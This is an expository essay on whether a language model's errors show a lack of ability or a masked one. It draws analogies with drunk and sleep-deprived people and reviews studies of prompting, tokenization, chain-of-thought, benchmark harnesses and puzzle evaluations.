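The most obvious reason to think a tired or drunk gymnast can still do a handstand when sober and rested is that people have seen the gymnast do one before. A model can also have a record of success, sometimes a much better one than any person's, because a tester can run it on thousands of sums. If it gets nearly all of them right with one prompt and fails with another, we have good reason to think the second prompt caused the failure.

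A model's successes are weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's are, though. Someone who passes a hard programming exam can usually do related things that the exam left out. *Can AI models reason like a human?* (2025) points out that tests are an imperfect proxy even for people, and that one model can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, in ways we don't fully understand. So if a model writes short programs well but fails to design a large one, its success with the short ones is weak evidence that it merely slipped up. To support that explanation, the success has to be at the same kind of task as the failure.

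Another difference is that the gymnast did her handstands before she failed, whereas a model's tester often looks for a successful prompt after the failure. A long enough search may find a prompt that succeeds by luck. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions by guessing. Its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but if a tester tries 200 prompts, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt yields a perfect score is about 18%. The tester should therefore try the winning prompt on new questions before treating it as the model's equivalent of being sober.

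We also know what is wrong with a drunk person, and can usually detect it without looking at the task she failed. A breath test measures alcohol whether or not the driver has crashed. People charged with drunk driving often blame lack of sleep instead, according to *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing* (Citek, Elmont and colleagues, 2015). The study tested 29 adults after a full night's rest and again after at least 24 hours awake, and reached the conclusion in its title, so the driver's excuse can be checked independently.

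Some excuses for a model's failure can be checked independently. A tester can see that the model ran out of tokens halfway through an answer, or that the tokenizer split a word. But often the failure itself is the only sign that something interfered. "Something about the prompt must have thrown it off" is then a guess, and about as informative as saying that something must have been wrong with a driver because she drove badly.

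The cause also has to be temporary, and this is where the comparison fits models worst. A drunk person's brain is in a different state than it was that morning. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are usually the same in every test, and only its input, its settings and the random draws differ. The model therefore has no internal impairment that would wear off with time.

The causes of poor human performance aren't always easy to detect either. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* describes a study of young pilots who drank in the evening. More than 14 hours later, with no alcohol left in their blood, they still did worse in a flight simulator than after a placebo. A tester who relied on a breath test would have declared them sober and might have blamed their poor performance on a lack of skill.

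In the winter of 1963–64, a student named Randy Gardner stayed awake for 264 hours for a school project. According to *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?*, his concentration, perception and higher mental processes suffered badly, but he was back to normal after a few nights' sleep. He did not have to relearn anything, which is strong evidence that he had not lost what he knew.

A tester who resamples a model sends it the same prompt again. If the model gets a certain sum right in 60% of these attempts, it is in the same condition when it fails as when it succeeds, so a correct answer after a wrong one isn't a recovery like sobering up. Removing an obstacle is closer to that kind of recovery. Some models are worse at remembering facts from the middle of a long document than from its beginning or end, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human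 Mistakes*. If a model misses a fact on page 40 but finds it when the tester moves it to page 1, the model could read the fact all along.

People can also correct themselves. Panko uses an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of us immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten, the bat would cost only 90 cents more. Most people who get this wrong can follow the correction at once, so we don't conclude that they can't subtract. Similarly, if a model gets the problem wrong when it must answer in one word but right when it can write out its working, the wrong answer is poor evidence that it can't solve the problem.

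A model's apology is much weaker evidence of ability than a person's. A model might withdraw a wrong answer because it has found the mistake, or because the user sounded displeased. A tester can distinguish the two by also challenging the model's correct answers. If it abandons those just as readily, it probably isn't withdrawing answers because it has found mistakes. Schneier and Sanders think that making a model double-check its work prevents some errors, but warn that models can give plausible and completely false explanations of their mistakes.

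It would be unfair to expect models to correct themselves better than people do. Panko reports that proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, and that a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in software. Impaired people also don't always know how impaired they are. In Lowrie and Brownlow's study, sleep-deprived drivers felt more capable after a cup of coffee but kept to their lanes slightly worse than before.

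Finally, drunk people get worse as they drink more. If a woman adds perfectly when sober, makes a few mistakes after two glasses of wine and many after six, the wine is very probably the cause. Someone who never learned to add gets sums wrong however much they drink, even when sober. This kind of evidence works rather well for models too, because testers can adjust many of the conditions by degrees. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a model gets 2% of a set of problems wrong when it may write 500 tokens, 20% wrong with 50 tokens and 70% wrong when it must answer at once. The lack of tokens is then the likely cause of the extra mistakes. If the model gets 70% wrong however much it writes, a lack of tokens doesn't explain the failures. A tester could do the same with temperature or document length.

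A defender who compares a model to a drunk person can often find real evidence for the comparison, and the dose test is probably the best of it. But the evidence has to be collected for the particular model and task, because the fact that people get drunk doesn't show that the comparison holds.

### Are a model's mistakes of a different kind?

Schneier and Sanders think that language models' mistakes differ from people's in how weird they are, not in how frequent or severe they are. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, and those mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often say "I don't know" when they are out of their depth. A model's mistakes, they say, come at seemingly random times and on any topic, so it might be as likely to claim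 that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. The model also sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

If they are right, this seriously weakens the third premise. We can work around drunk people because their mistakes are predictable. We take their car keys, wait until morning and trust them again. If a model's mistakes have no such pattern, nobody knows when to trust it. Some of its mistakes also look worse than lapses. A drunk accountant may add up a bill wrongly, but she doesn't forget what money is. If she did forget, even for a minute, we would wonder whether she had ever understood it and whether her correct answers came from something other than understanding.

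But it is less clear that scattered mistakes support the argument from failure. If a model lacked the ability to do calculus, its errors in calculus should be frequent and clustered. A few errors spread evenly over calculus, cooking and geography look more like general unreliability than a gap in one subject. So someone defending the model's ability could accept Schneier and Sanders's account of how the errors are distributed and conclude that a single wrong answer in calculus is almost no evidence that the model can't do calculus. The scattered errors are still a good reason not to rely on the model, which was their main concern.

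I would also want to see the distribution of errors measured. Schneier and Sanders give examples but no counts, and they were describing the models of January 2025. Their description of errors as evenly spread fits poorly with the observation in *Can AI models reason like a human?* that one model can be excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. If that observation is right, a model's errors do cluster, but in places where we wouldn't expect a person's to.

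Human lapses are less orderly than the contrast suggests. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss* reports that people who have lost sleep have more lapses of attention and vary more from one moment to the next. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* reports that they also fall back on habit instead of doing what the task requires. The driver in the simulator left the road because they dozed off, not because that stretch was difficult.

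Schneier and Sanders themselves list several ways in which models err like people. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer, just as they change the results of opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names when asked about obscure ones, which may resemble the human habit of going with whatever comes to mind first. Swindlers use some of the same tricks on people that get models to break their rules, such as claiming to be someone else. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard symbols, would not fool a person.

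The best experimental evidence of a shared weakness comes from tests of logic. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, as replacing "roses" with "cats" shows. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what an argument is about affects how well people judge its logic. Another example is the Wason selection task, which asks people which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. Most people get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but do much better when it is about who may drink beer.

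*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with leading models of the time on this task, on judging whether syllogisms like the one about roses are valid, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models showed many of the same patterns as the people on all three, and both were more accurate when the content supported the correct inference.

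This result makes it hard to argue that a model swayed by subject matter can't reason logically, because by that standard most people can't either. Some psychologists might accept that conclusion about people, since content effects are central to an old dispute about whether human reasoning is abstract at all. But we shouldn't draw a harsher conclusion about a model than about a person from the same pattern of errors unless we have some further reason. One such reason may be that the models learned from text that people wrote, and could have picked up the pattern there without sharing whatever produces it in us.

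Content effects don't support the comparison with tired or drunk people in particular, though, because they occur in people who are sober and well rested.

### "Humans make mistakes too"

This reply annoys critics of language models, and they have a point. No result can count against the model if someone takes every success as a sign of human-like intelligence and every failure as a sign of human-like weakness. The same reply could also defend systems that plainly lack the ability, such as UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random and gets sums wrong too.

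We don't excuse every failure in people, either. Driving examiners know that everyone makes mistakes, and they still fail candidates. When someone who is sober, rested and trying can't reverse into a parking space after ten attempts, we conclude that she can't do it yet. We accept drunkenness as an excuse partly because it stops applying once the person is sober. Lowrie and Brownlow left several weeks between sessions so that their drivers could recover, and if one of the drivers had done just as badly when rested, they could no longer have blamed lack of sleep. Anyone who wants to excuse a model's failure in the same way should also say what interfered, remove it, and lower their opinion of the model if it fails again.

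People sometimes infer inability from error too quickly. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, whose observations didn't match his own. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use the case to show how readily we blame a failure on the person. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied what had happened and identified systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. His findings cleared Kinnebrook. If Bessel had only said that all astronomers make mistakes, Maskelyne could have replied that Kinnebrook made more.

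### A person who is never sober

The usual excuse for drunk people assumes that they will be sober again. The following thought experiment removes that assumption.

Nora is a bookkeeper with a rare condition that keeps her blood alcohol at 0.1% all her life. When she adds up columns of figures, she gets 30% of them wrong. Her doctors believe that without the alcohol she would get only 2% wrong, with no further training. Does she have a masked ability to add reliably, or does she lack the ability?

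Vetter and Jaster's account can support either answer. They write that when an ability is masked, the mechanism responsible for the behaviour stays in place, but something outside the mechanism keeps it from working. This description doesn't require the obstacle to go away. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and presumably would be even if nobody ever unpacked it. If the doctors are right about Nora, her mechanism for adding is intact, so she has the ability.

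But Vetter and Jaster also say that general abilities depend mainly on a person's stable and largely intrinsic properties, which is why a drunken evening doesn't remove them. Nora's drunkenness is as stable and intrinsic as her height. If we count it among the facts about her, she can't add reliably. Saying that she can because she could if she were sober makes no more sense than saying that a short man can reach the top shelf because he could if he were tall. On Jaster's account, whether Nora can add reliably depends on whether situations in which she is sober count as relevant. Her success rate is 98% if they do and 70% if only her actual condition counts.

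I don't think any further fact settles which of these ways of counting is right, but the doctors still need evidence for their belief. We can check an ordinary drunk person's sober record or test her the next morning, but we can do neither with Nora. The doctors have to rely on something else, such as a study of her brain or the effect of a drug that lowers her blood alcohol slightly. If her error rate fell from 30% to 22% when her blood alcohol was lowered to 0.08%, and to 15% at 0.06%, their belief would be reasonable, though still an extrapolation. Without any such evidence, the claim that she could do it if she were sober would be unsupported.

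Whether Nora lacks the ability or is only too drunk to use it makes no difference to a client who needs correct accounts this week. Three columns in ten will be wrong either way, and he should hire someone to check them or go elsewhere. The difference would matter to him if she were likely to sober up, because she could then do the work if alcohol had been masking her ability, but would need lessons if she lacked it. It would also matter a great deal to someone who relied on Nora being unable to do something. For example, a jailer whose prisoner is too drunk to pick the lock should find out whether the prisoner could do it sober.

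For its users, a language model that fails in every condition they can arrange is in Nora's position, even if a researcher could get it to succeed with another prompt. Unlike Nora's client, though, they can ask the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, because a machine doesn't get tired or fed up. If each answer were wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 25 answers would be wrong less than 2% of the time. But asking again won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

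## Causes of failure other than a missing ability

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factors that can make a model fail. A test may demand something besides the ability in question, the model may be limited to too little computation, or one mechanism inside the model may disrupt another. Similar factors affect people and animals. An animal may fail the mirror test for self-recognition because it has no interest in removing the mark on its body. A student may be unable to solve a problem in her head that she could solve on paper, and a bilingual child may miss a word in one language because the other language interferes.

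These comparisons don't prove anything about language models, which presumably have no separate faculties of motivation or memory. The evidence has to come from experiments in which a model fails under one condition and succeeds under another.

### Asking a question and measuring a probability

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. The obvious method is to show it both sentences and ask which is better English. To answer, the model has to interpret the question, keep track of which sentence was number 1, and reply in the right form. The tester can avoid all of this by reading off the probability that the model gives to each sentence. For a sentence with tokens t_1 to t_n, that is

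P(sentence) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × … × p(t_n | t_1, …, t_{n−1}).

The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Because the two sentences differ in only one word, their length and subject matter can't explain the difference in probability.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (weights). They asked every question twice, with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. Measuring probabilities generally gave better results than asking. When asked, the models in two of the five families scored barely better than chance.

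Hu and Frank found similar gaps in other tasks. Models were better at predicting the last word of a passage when the researchers measured its probability than when they asked which word was most likely to come next. For two kinds of reasoning problem, number puzzles and variants of the bat-and-ball problem, they compared free answers with a choice between set answers.

Hu and Frank were mainly interested in how the gap changes with the size of the model. For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured it as a difference in log odds. If a is the model's accuracy on the less demanding version of the test and b its accuracy on the more demanding one, the gap is

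ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b)).

For example, a hypothetical small model that scores 80% on the less demanding test and 55% on the more demanding one has a gap of 1.19 in log-odds, while a large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. In Hu and Frank's experiments, the gap shrank significantly with model size in three of the four tasks, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It did not shrink significantly for the bat-and-ball problems. They also tested one model at ten points during its training on two of the tasks, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

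One explanation for why larger models do better on a test is that they cope better with whatever the test adds to the task, such as interpreting a question or carrying a result across the rest of the prompt. A small model may have learned grammar but be unable to do these other things at the same time. Similarly, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can name anything themselves. A test that requires speech would miss what they understand, but would work well enough for a ten-year-old.

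A demanding test can exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. If an ability seems to appear suddenly at a certain size, part of the improvement may come from larger models being better at taking the test.

Whether the extra demand is extraneous depends on which ability we mean. Someone who wants a proofreader needs a model that can say which sentence is wrong, so asking it that question is the right test. Choosing between set answers is also not always easier than producing one. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

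All 13 models date from early 2024 or earlier and were trained only to predict text. The gap narrows as models get larger, so it is probably small for today's leading models on questions this simple. More complicated tests can still add demands that affect performance.

### Unequal tests for people and models

Comparing models with people can mislead if the people get more help. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on sentences with one clause inside another. An example of such a sentence is "The athletes that the coach near the judges admires are tired." After "judges", the model should give "admires" a higher probability than "admire", because the verb's subject is "coach".

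In the preprint *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz and colleagues tested four Transformers, including versions of GPT-2. The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and its verb were close together, as in "the coach admires", but in one condition where the two were further apart, they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. People had scored above chance in an earlier study. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the researchers concluded that Transformers are fundamentally limited in how they handle long-range nesting.

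A model with no information about whether the subject was singular or plural would choose the right verb about half the time. The models did worse than that, which suggests that something consistently led them to the wrong verb. The nearest noun ("judges" in the example) is a likely cause.

As Millière and Rathkopf report, Andrew Lampinen replied in 2024 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the bare sentences. When he gave models a prompt with a few examples to make up for this, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

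The examples could only have shown the models what kind of text to continue and which pattern to follow, much as practice trials do for a volunteer. They couldn't have told the models which verb to use in a new sentence. So the earlier result still describes how GPT-2 did on bare sentences, but it can't show a fundamental limit on Transformers, because other Transformers could handle such sentences under fairer conditions. In 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues were still warning about comparisons in which people get practice trials and attention checks and models get neither.

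### Permission to reject a question

GPT-3 tended to answer absurd questions as if they made sense. This did not necessarily show that it could not recognise nonsense, because it was trained to continue text, and a question in a list of questions and answers is most likely to be followed by an answer. A user called rictic on the online forum LessWrong therefore told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had happened. The user claimed that GPT-3 could often distinguish the two with this prompt.

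Davis (2022), who had earlier tested GPT-3 with Marcus, suspected that the model was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw that the prompt was flawed, because "Yo be real" is a natural reply both to nonsense and to a sensible question that nobody could expect you to answer. He added "I don't know" as a third option, gave one example of each kind of reply, and ran about two dozen questions.

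When Davis asked GPT-3 for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, it correctly replied "yo be real". But it gave the same reply to three meaningful questions, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave a definite answer to seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that it told the three categories of question apart better than chance, but not reliably, and warned that the sample was very small. He published every question he had run with this prompt, so the results were not a selection of the worst replies.

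Both of them were partly right. Changing the prompt did bring out some ability to recognise nonsense, so the earlier failures had been misleading. But GPT-3 still recognised nonsense poorly when the prompt explicitly invited it to. Removing an obstacle shows how much of a failure the obstacle explains, and here much of the failure remained. The result applies only to GPT-3. We can't draw conclusions from it about current models, because developers now train chatbots to follow instructions.

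### Letters that the model doesn't receive

The tokenizer is probably the best-known reason for excusing a model's mistakes. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses it to explain why language models, "until recently", could not count the r's in "strawberry". A model receives tokens instead of letters, so it has to have learned which letters each token contains, whereas a person looking at the word can see them.

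If tokenization were the whole explanation, how the tokenizer splits a word should make a large difference to counting. Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested this in *CharBench* with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They ran seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, at temperature 0. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and the best of them, GPT-4o, did so 89% of the time. It is therefore too strong to say that even these models could not count letters.

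The average correlation between correct counting and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. It was −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. The models did worse with long words and repeated letters, as one would expect from a system that is bad at counting.

Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position. They found the first occurrence of a letter 44% of the time and the last occurrence 32% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in both tasks correlated more strongly with the length of the token containing the letter (−0.25 and −0.26) than with any other property that Uzan and Pinter measured. A long token apparently makes it harder for the model to recover the order of the letters inside it.

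These correlations don't rule out the tokenizer as a cause of counting errors. Every word in the study reached the models as tokens, so Uzan and Pinter could compare different ways of splitting words, but not token input with letter input. Similarly, if everyone in a room wears badly scratched glasses, the pattern of scratches may hardly predict who misreads a sign, but the glasses could still be causing the errors.

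Giving the model a word one letter at a time may not stop tokenization from interfering with letter counting. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text as single characters rebuild the words internally and then rely on those words instead of reasoning directly about the characters. A correct count of separated letters is still good evidence that the model can count them, but an incorrect count may be due to interference from the tokens it learned in training.

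### Too few steps before the answer

A model may also fail because it must answer before it has done enough computation. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result must wait for a later layer. With L layers, the first token of a direct answer can depend on at most about L sequential steps, however hard the question is.

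Writing an intermediate token gives the model more steps, because it then runs through its layers again with that token as part of the input. After n intermediate tokens, a result may have passed through about

(n + 1) × L

layers in sequence. Suppose a prompt describes 200 people passing a parcel from one to another, in jumbled order, and asks who has it at the end. A model that writes down each new holder needs to look up only one hand-over at a time. A model that must answer at once has to trace the whole route in a single pass. It might manage by combining hand-overs in pairs and then combining the pairs, so the number of layers is only a rough guide to what it can do.

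Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) showing that Transformers cannot solve many problems of this sequential kind in a single pass. Each further token can extend what they can compute, so a chain of thought can lift this limit on direct answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and a tester can control how many tokens they may use. Millière and Rathkopf also cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who found that letting models use more tokens improved scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

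A chain of thought gives a model extra computation but also puts the problem into words, and either could explain why it helps. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) makes it possible to separate the two, because it can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the tester chooses before it produces any text. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". With more repetitions, "glow sticks" became the dominant answer.

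One such reversal is weak evidence, since there were only two candidates and some reversals will happen by luck. But Geiping and colleagues also found that the model's scores on whole benchmarks improved with more repetitions. The weights and the question stayed the same throughout, so a failure after a few repetitions shows that the model can't solve the problem that quickly, which matters to anyone who needs a fast answer, but not that it lacks the ability.

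### Two scores on the same day

A test's set-up can still have a large effect on a model's score, as the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best scores on the same set of games were 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another.

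The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds the task to the model, manages its memory and gives it any tools. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

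ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. More reasoning generally helped in the Standard harness, but not enough to make up for losing earlier thoughts. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

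OpenAI had explained the problem that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept a record of moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

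OpenAI ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in that result. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are better evidence because they come from the benchmark's organisers. Lost memory also doesn't explain all of Sol's difficulties, since even after the change Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

ARC Prize uses Astra's lower score, 62.7%, for comparisons because the Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions. Sol had scored 7.8% in its official test with that harness, so the two scores can be compared directly. Many reports instead compare 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes improvements in the model and the harness. ARC Prize also believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now publishes both kinds of score.

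But the most comparable score isn't necessarily the best evidence of what Astra can do. If reliable success under some suitable conditions is enough to show that a model can do a task, the Provider Adapter result shows that Astra can learn these games. The main worry is that the harness might have supplied the solutions, as happened in a test described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. With a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had put strategies for the known game into the software, and these didn't transfer.

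François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the same distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided testers report them along with the cost. The Provider Adapter preserves what the model worked out and adds no knowledge of the games.

Deciding what to write down could still be considered part of learning a game. If so, the Standard harness tests a somewhat broader ability that includes keeping good notes, and Astra has less of it. This is a fair way to interpret the lower score, but it is harder to defend as a comparison with people, because ARC Prize's volunteers had no scratch pad but could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

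### Competing mechanisms

Interference between mechanisms is harder to detect because its cause lies inside the model. The clearest examples come from small networks trained to do modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

A network can be trained on some of the possible sums and then tested on the others. At first it memorises the sums it was trained on. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Nanda and colleagues (2022) showed that it later forms a circuit, a set of connected parts, that can calculate any sum. For a while it still does badly on new sums because the memorised answers continue to affect its output. Its performance improves once further training has removed them.

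A network can contain the right method and still give the wrong answer, because several circuits add to the raw score of each possible answer. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented figures, that the general circuit adds 3 points to the right answer and memorised material adds 4 points to a wrong one. The network then gives the wrong answer. Without the memorised material, the same general circuit would produce the right one.

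Interference can continue after training. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that fully trained networks can contain several circuits for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that in such networks, a rough shortcut could sometimes override a better method.

They argue that the network has the ability even if something else sometimes suppresses it, because the general circuit is a separate mechanism that researchers can isolate and show to work. They offer this in reply to the objection that the result only shows that the network's competence is fragile.

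The reply is convincing about what the network contains, but it doesn't settle what the network can do. A user can't remove the memorised answers with a better prompt. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the network lacks the ability if no prompt, setting or tool makes it reliable. Editing its weights to remove the interference would, on their account, produce a different model. Millière and Rathkopf would say the network already has the competence. This disagreement is like the one about Nora, the bookkeeper who is never sober.

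In full-sized language models, researchers can rarely isolate the mechanisms so neatly, and they often have to guess from the pattern of mistakes whether something interfered with an ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It was correct 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 may have had a general decoding method that its tendency to produce likely text sometimes overrode, or it may have had no such method and partly guessed at plausible sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues take the size of the gap as a sign that GPT-4's understanding wasn't robust. They add that reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

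We can't tell from the scores alone which of these explanations is right. Interference would be more likely if most of GPT-4's wrong answers to the unlikely messages differed from the solution by only one word, with a common word in place of a rare one, and guessing would be more likely if they were fluent sentences unrelated to the coded text.

### When is a demand really extraneous?

A dispute about analogies shows that whether a failure counts as a missing ability can depend on what we call "auxiliary". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.

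Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. Suppose the new alphabet begins

x l w k b f z t n j.

In a puzzle with a reordered alphabet, if "x l w" changes to "x l b", then "f z t" should change to "f z j", because j comes two places after t in that alphabet. The models did worse on puzzles like this, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

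Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the scrambled version also requires the model to count positions in the list, which language models of the time did badly unless they could run a program to do it. On their view, the models might have understood the analogy but picked the wrong letter. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic, noting that the counting is trivial for a person with the list in front of her, so the puzzle makes an extra demand on the model that it hardly makes on her.

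One proposed test for such cases counts a demand as auxiliary for a system if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal success. Suppose a model solves the ordinary letter puzzles because it has memorised which letter comes two places after which. Counting plays no part in that success, so its failure to count in a scrambled alphabet would be auxiliary. By the same reasoning, a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam would be excused for failing new questions, since working out answers plays no part in her success with the old ones. But she fails the new questions precisely because she can't work out the answers.

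Millière and Rathkopf can avoid this by requiring, as they do for Hu and Frank's experiment, that the demand be conceptually independent of the ability. Commenting on your own grammar is clearly different from having grammar, but counting along an unfamiliar list is less clearly separate from reasoning by analogy. Counting out the new letter is separate if reasoning by analogy means noticing that the last letter moves forward two places, but it is part of the ability if reasoning by analogy means applying a relation to unfamiliar material and getting the right result. Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether the models' ability was general, so the broader meaning is reasonable.

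Testers can find out where a model goes wrong even if the two sides never agree on what to call analogy. They can ask it directly which letter comes two places after t in the scrambled list. If it usually gets this wrong, its failures on the puzzles are weak evidence that it missed the relation. They can also number the letters in the prompt, so that x is 1, l is 2 and so on. If the model then solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle. If it reliably answers the direct question and still fails the numbered puzzles, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failures.

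### Obstacles that shape what a model learns

The idea of an auxiliary factor comes partly from research on children, where it has recently drawn a different kind of criticism. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) is about how children come to understand other people's minds. A child may fail a test of this understanding because she misunderstands what the experimenter is asking. Psychologists often treat that misunderstanding as a problem with the test, irrelevant to what the child knows about minds.

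The paper argues that performance factors sometimes affect how an ability develops. A child who gets better at working out what speakers mean also attends to different things and can learn different things from conversation, which affects how her understanding of minds develops. The paper therefore distinguishes synchronic factors, which affect only how well a child can show what she knows at the time of the test, from diachronic factors, which affect what she comes to know over the years.

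A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so an obstacle during a test can't change what the model has learned, but an obstacle during training can. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment with five-digit numbers, the model that received the numbers in multi-digit pieces failed to learn to add them. The tokenizer kept the model from acquiring the ability rather than hiding one it already had, so attributing the failure to the tokenizer would have been correct but wouldn't have been a good reason to think that the model could add.

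The same tokenizer may hide an ability or prevent a model from learning it, depending on the model and the task. A tester can first give the trained model the numbers digit by digit. If it now adds correctly, the tokenizer was hiding the ability. If it still fails, a little further training on separate digits may help show how much the model had left to learn.

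## When the test is at fault

Short token budgets and awkward tokenizers make it harder for a model to give the right answer. But sometimes a question has no right answer, or the tester marks the right answer wrong. Failing such a question is no evidence about the model's abilities, because anyone would fail it. An unsolvable puzzle played a part in a well-known 2025 dispute about whether language models can reason.

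### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) investigated where reasoning models break down. They distrusted published mathematics tests because the answers may have been in the models' training data. Instead, they chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless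 their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size n | Size at which accuracy had typically collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
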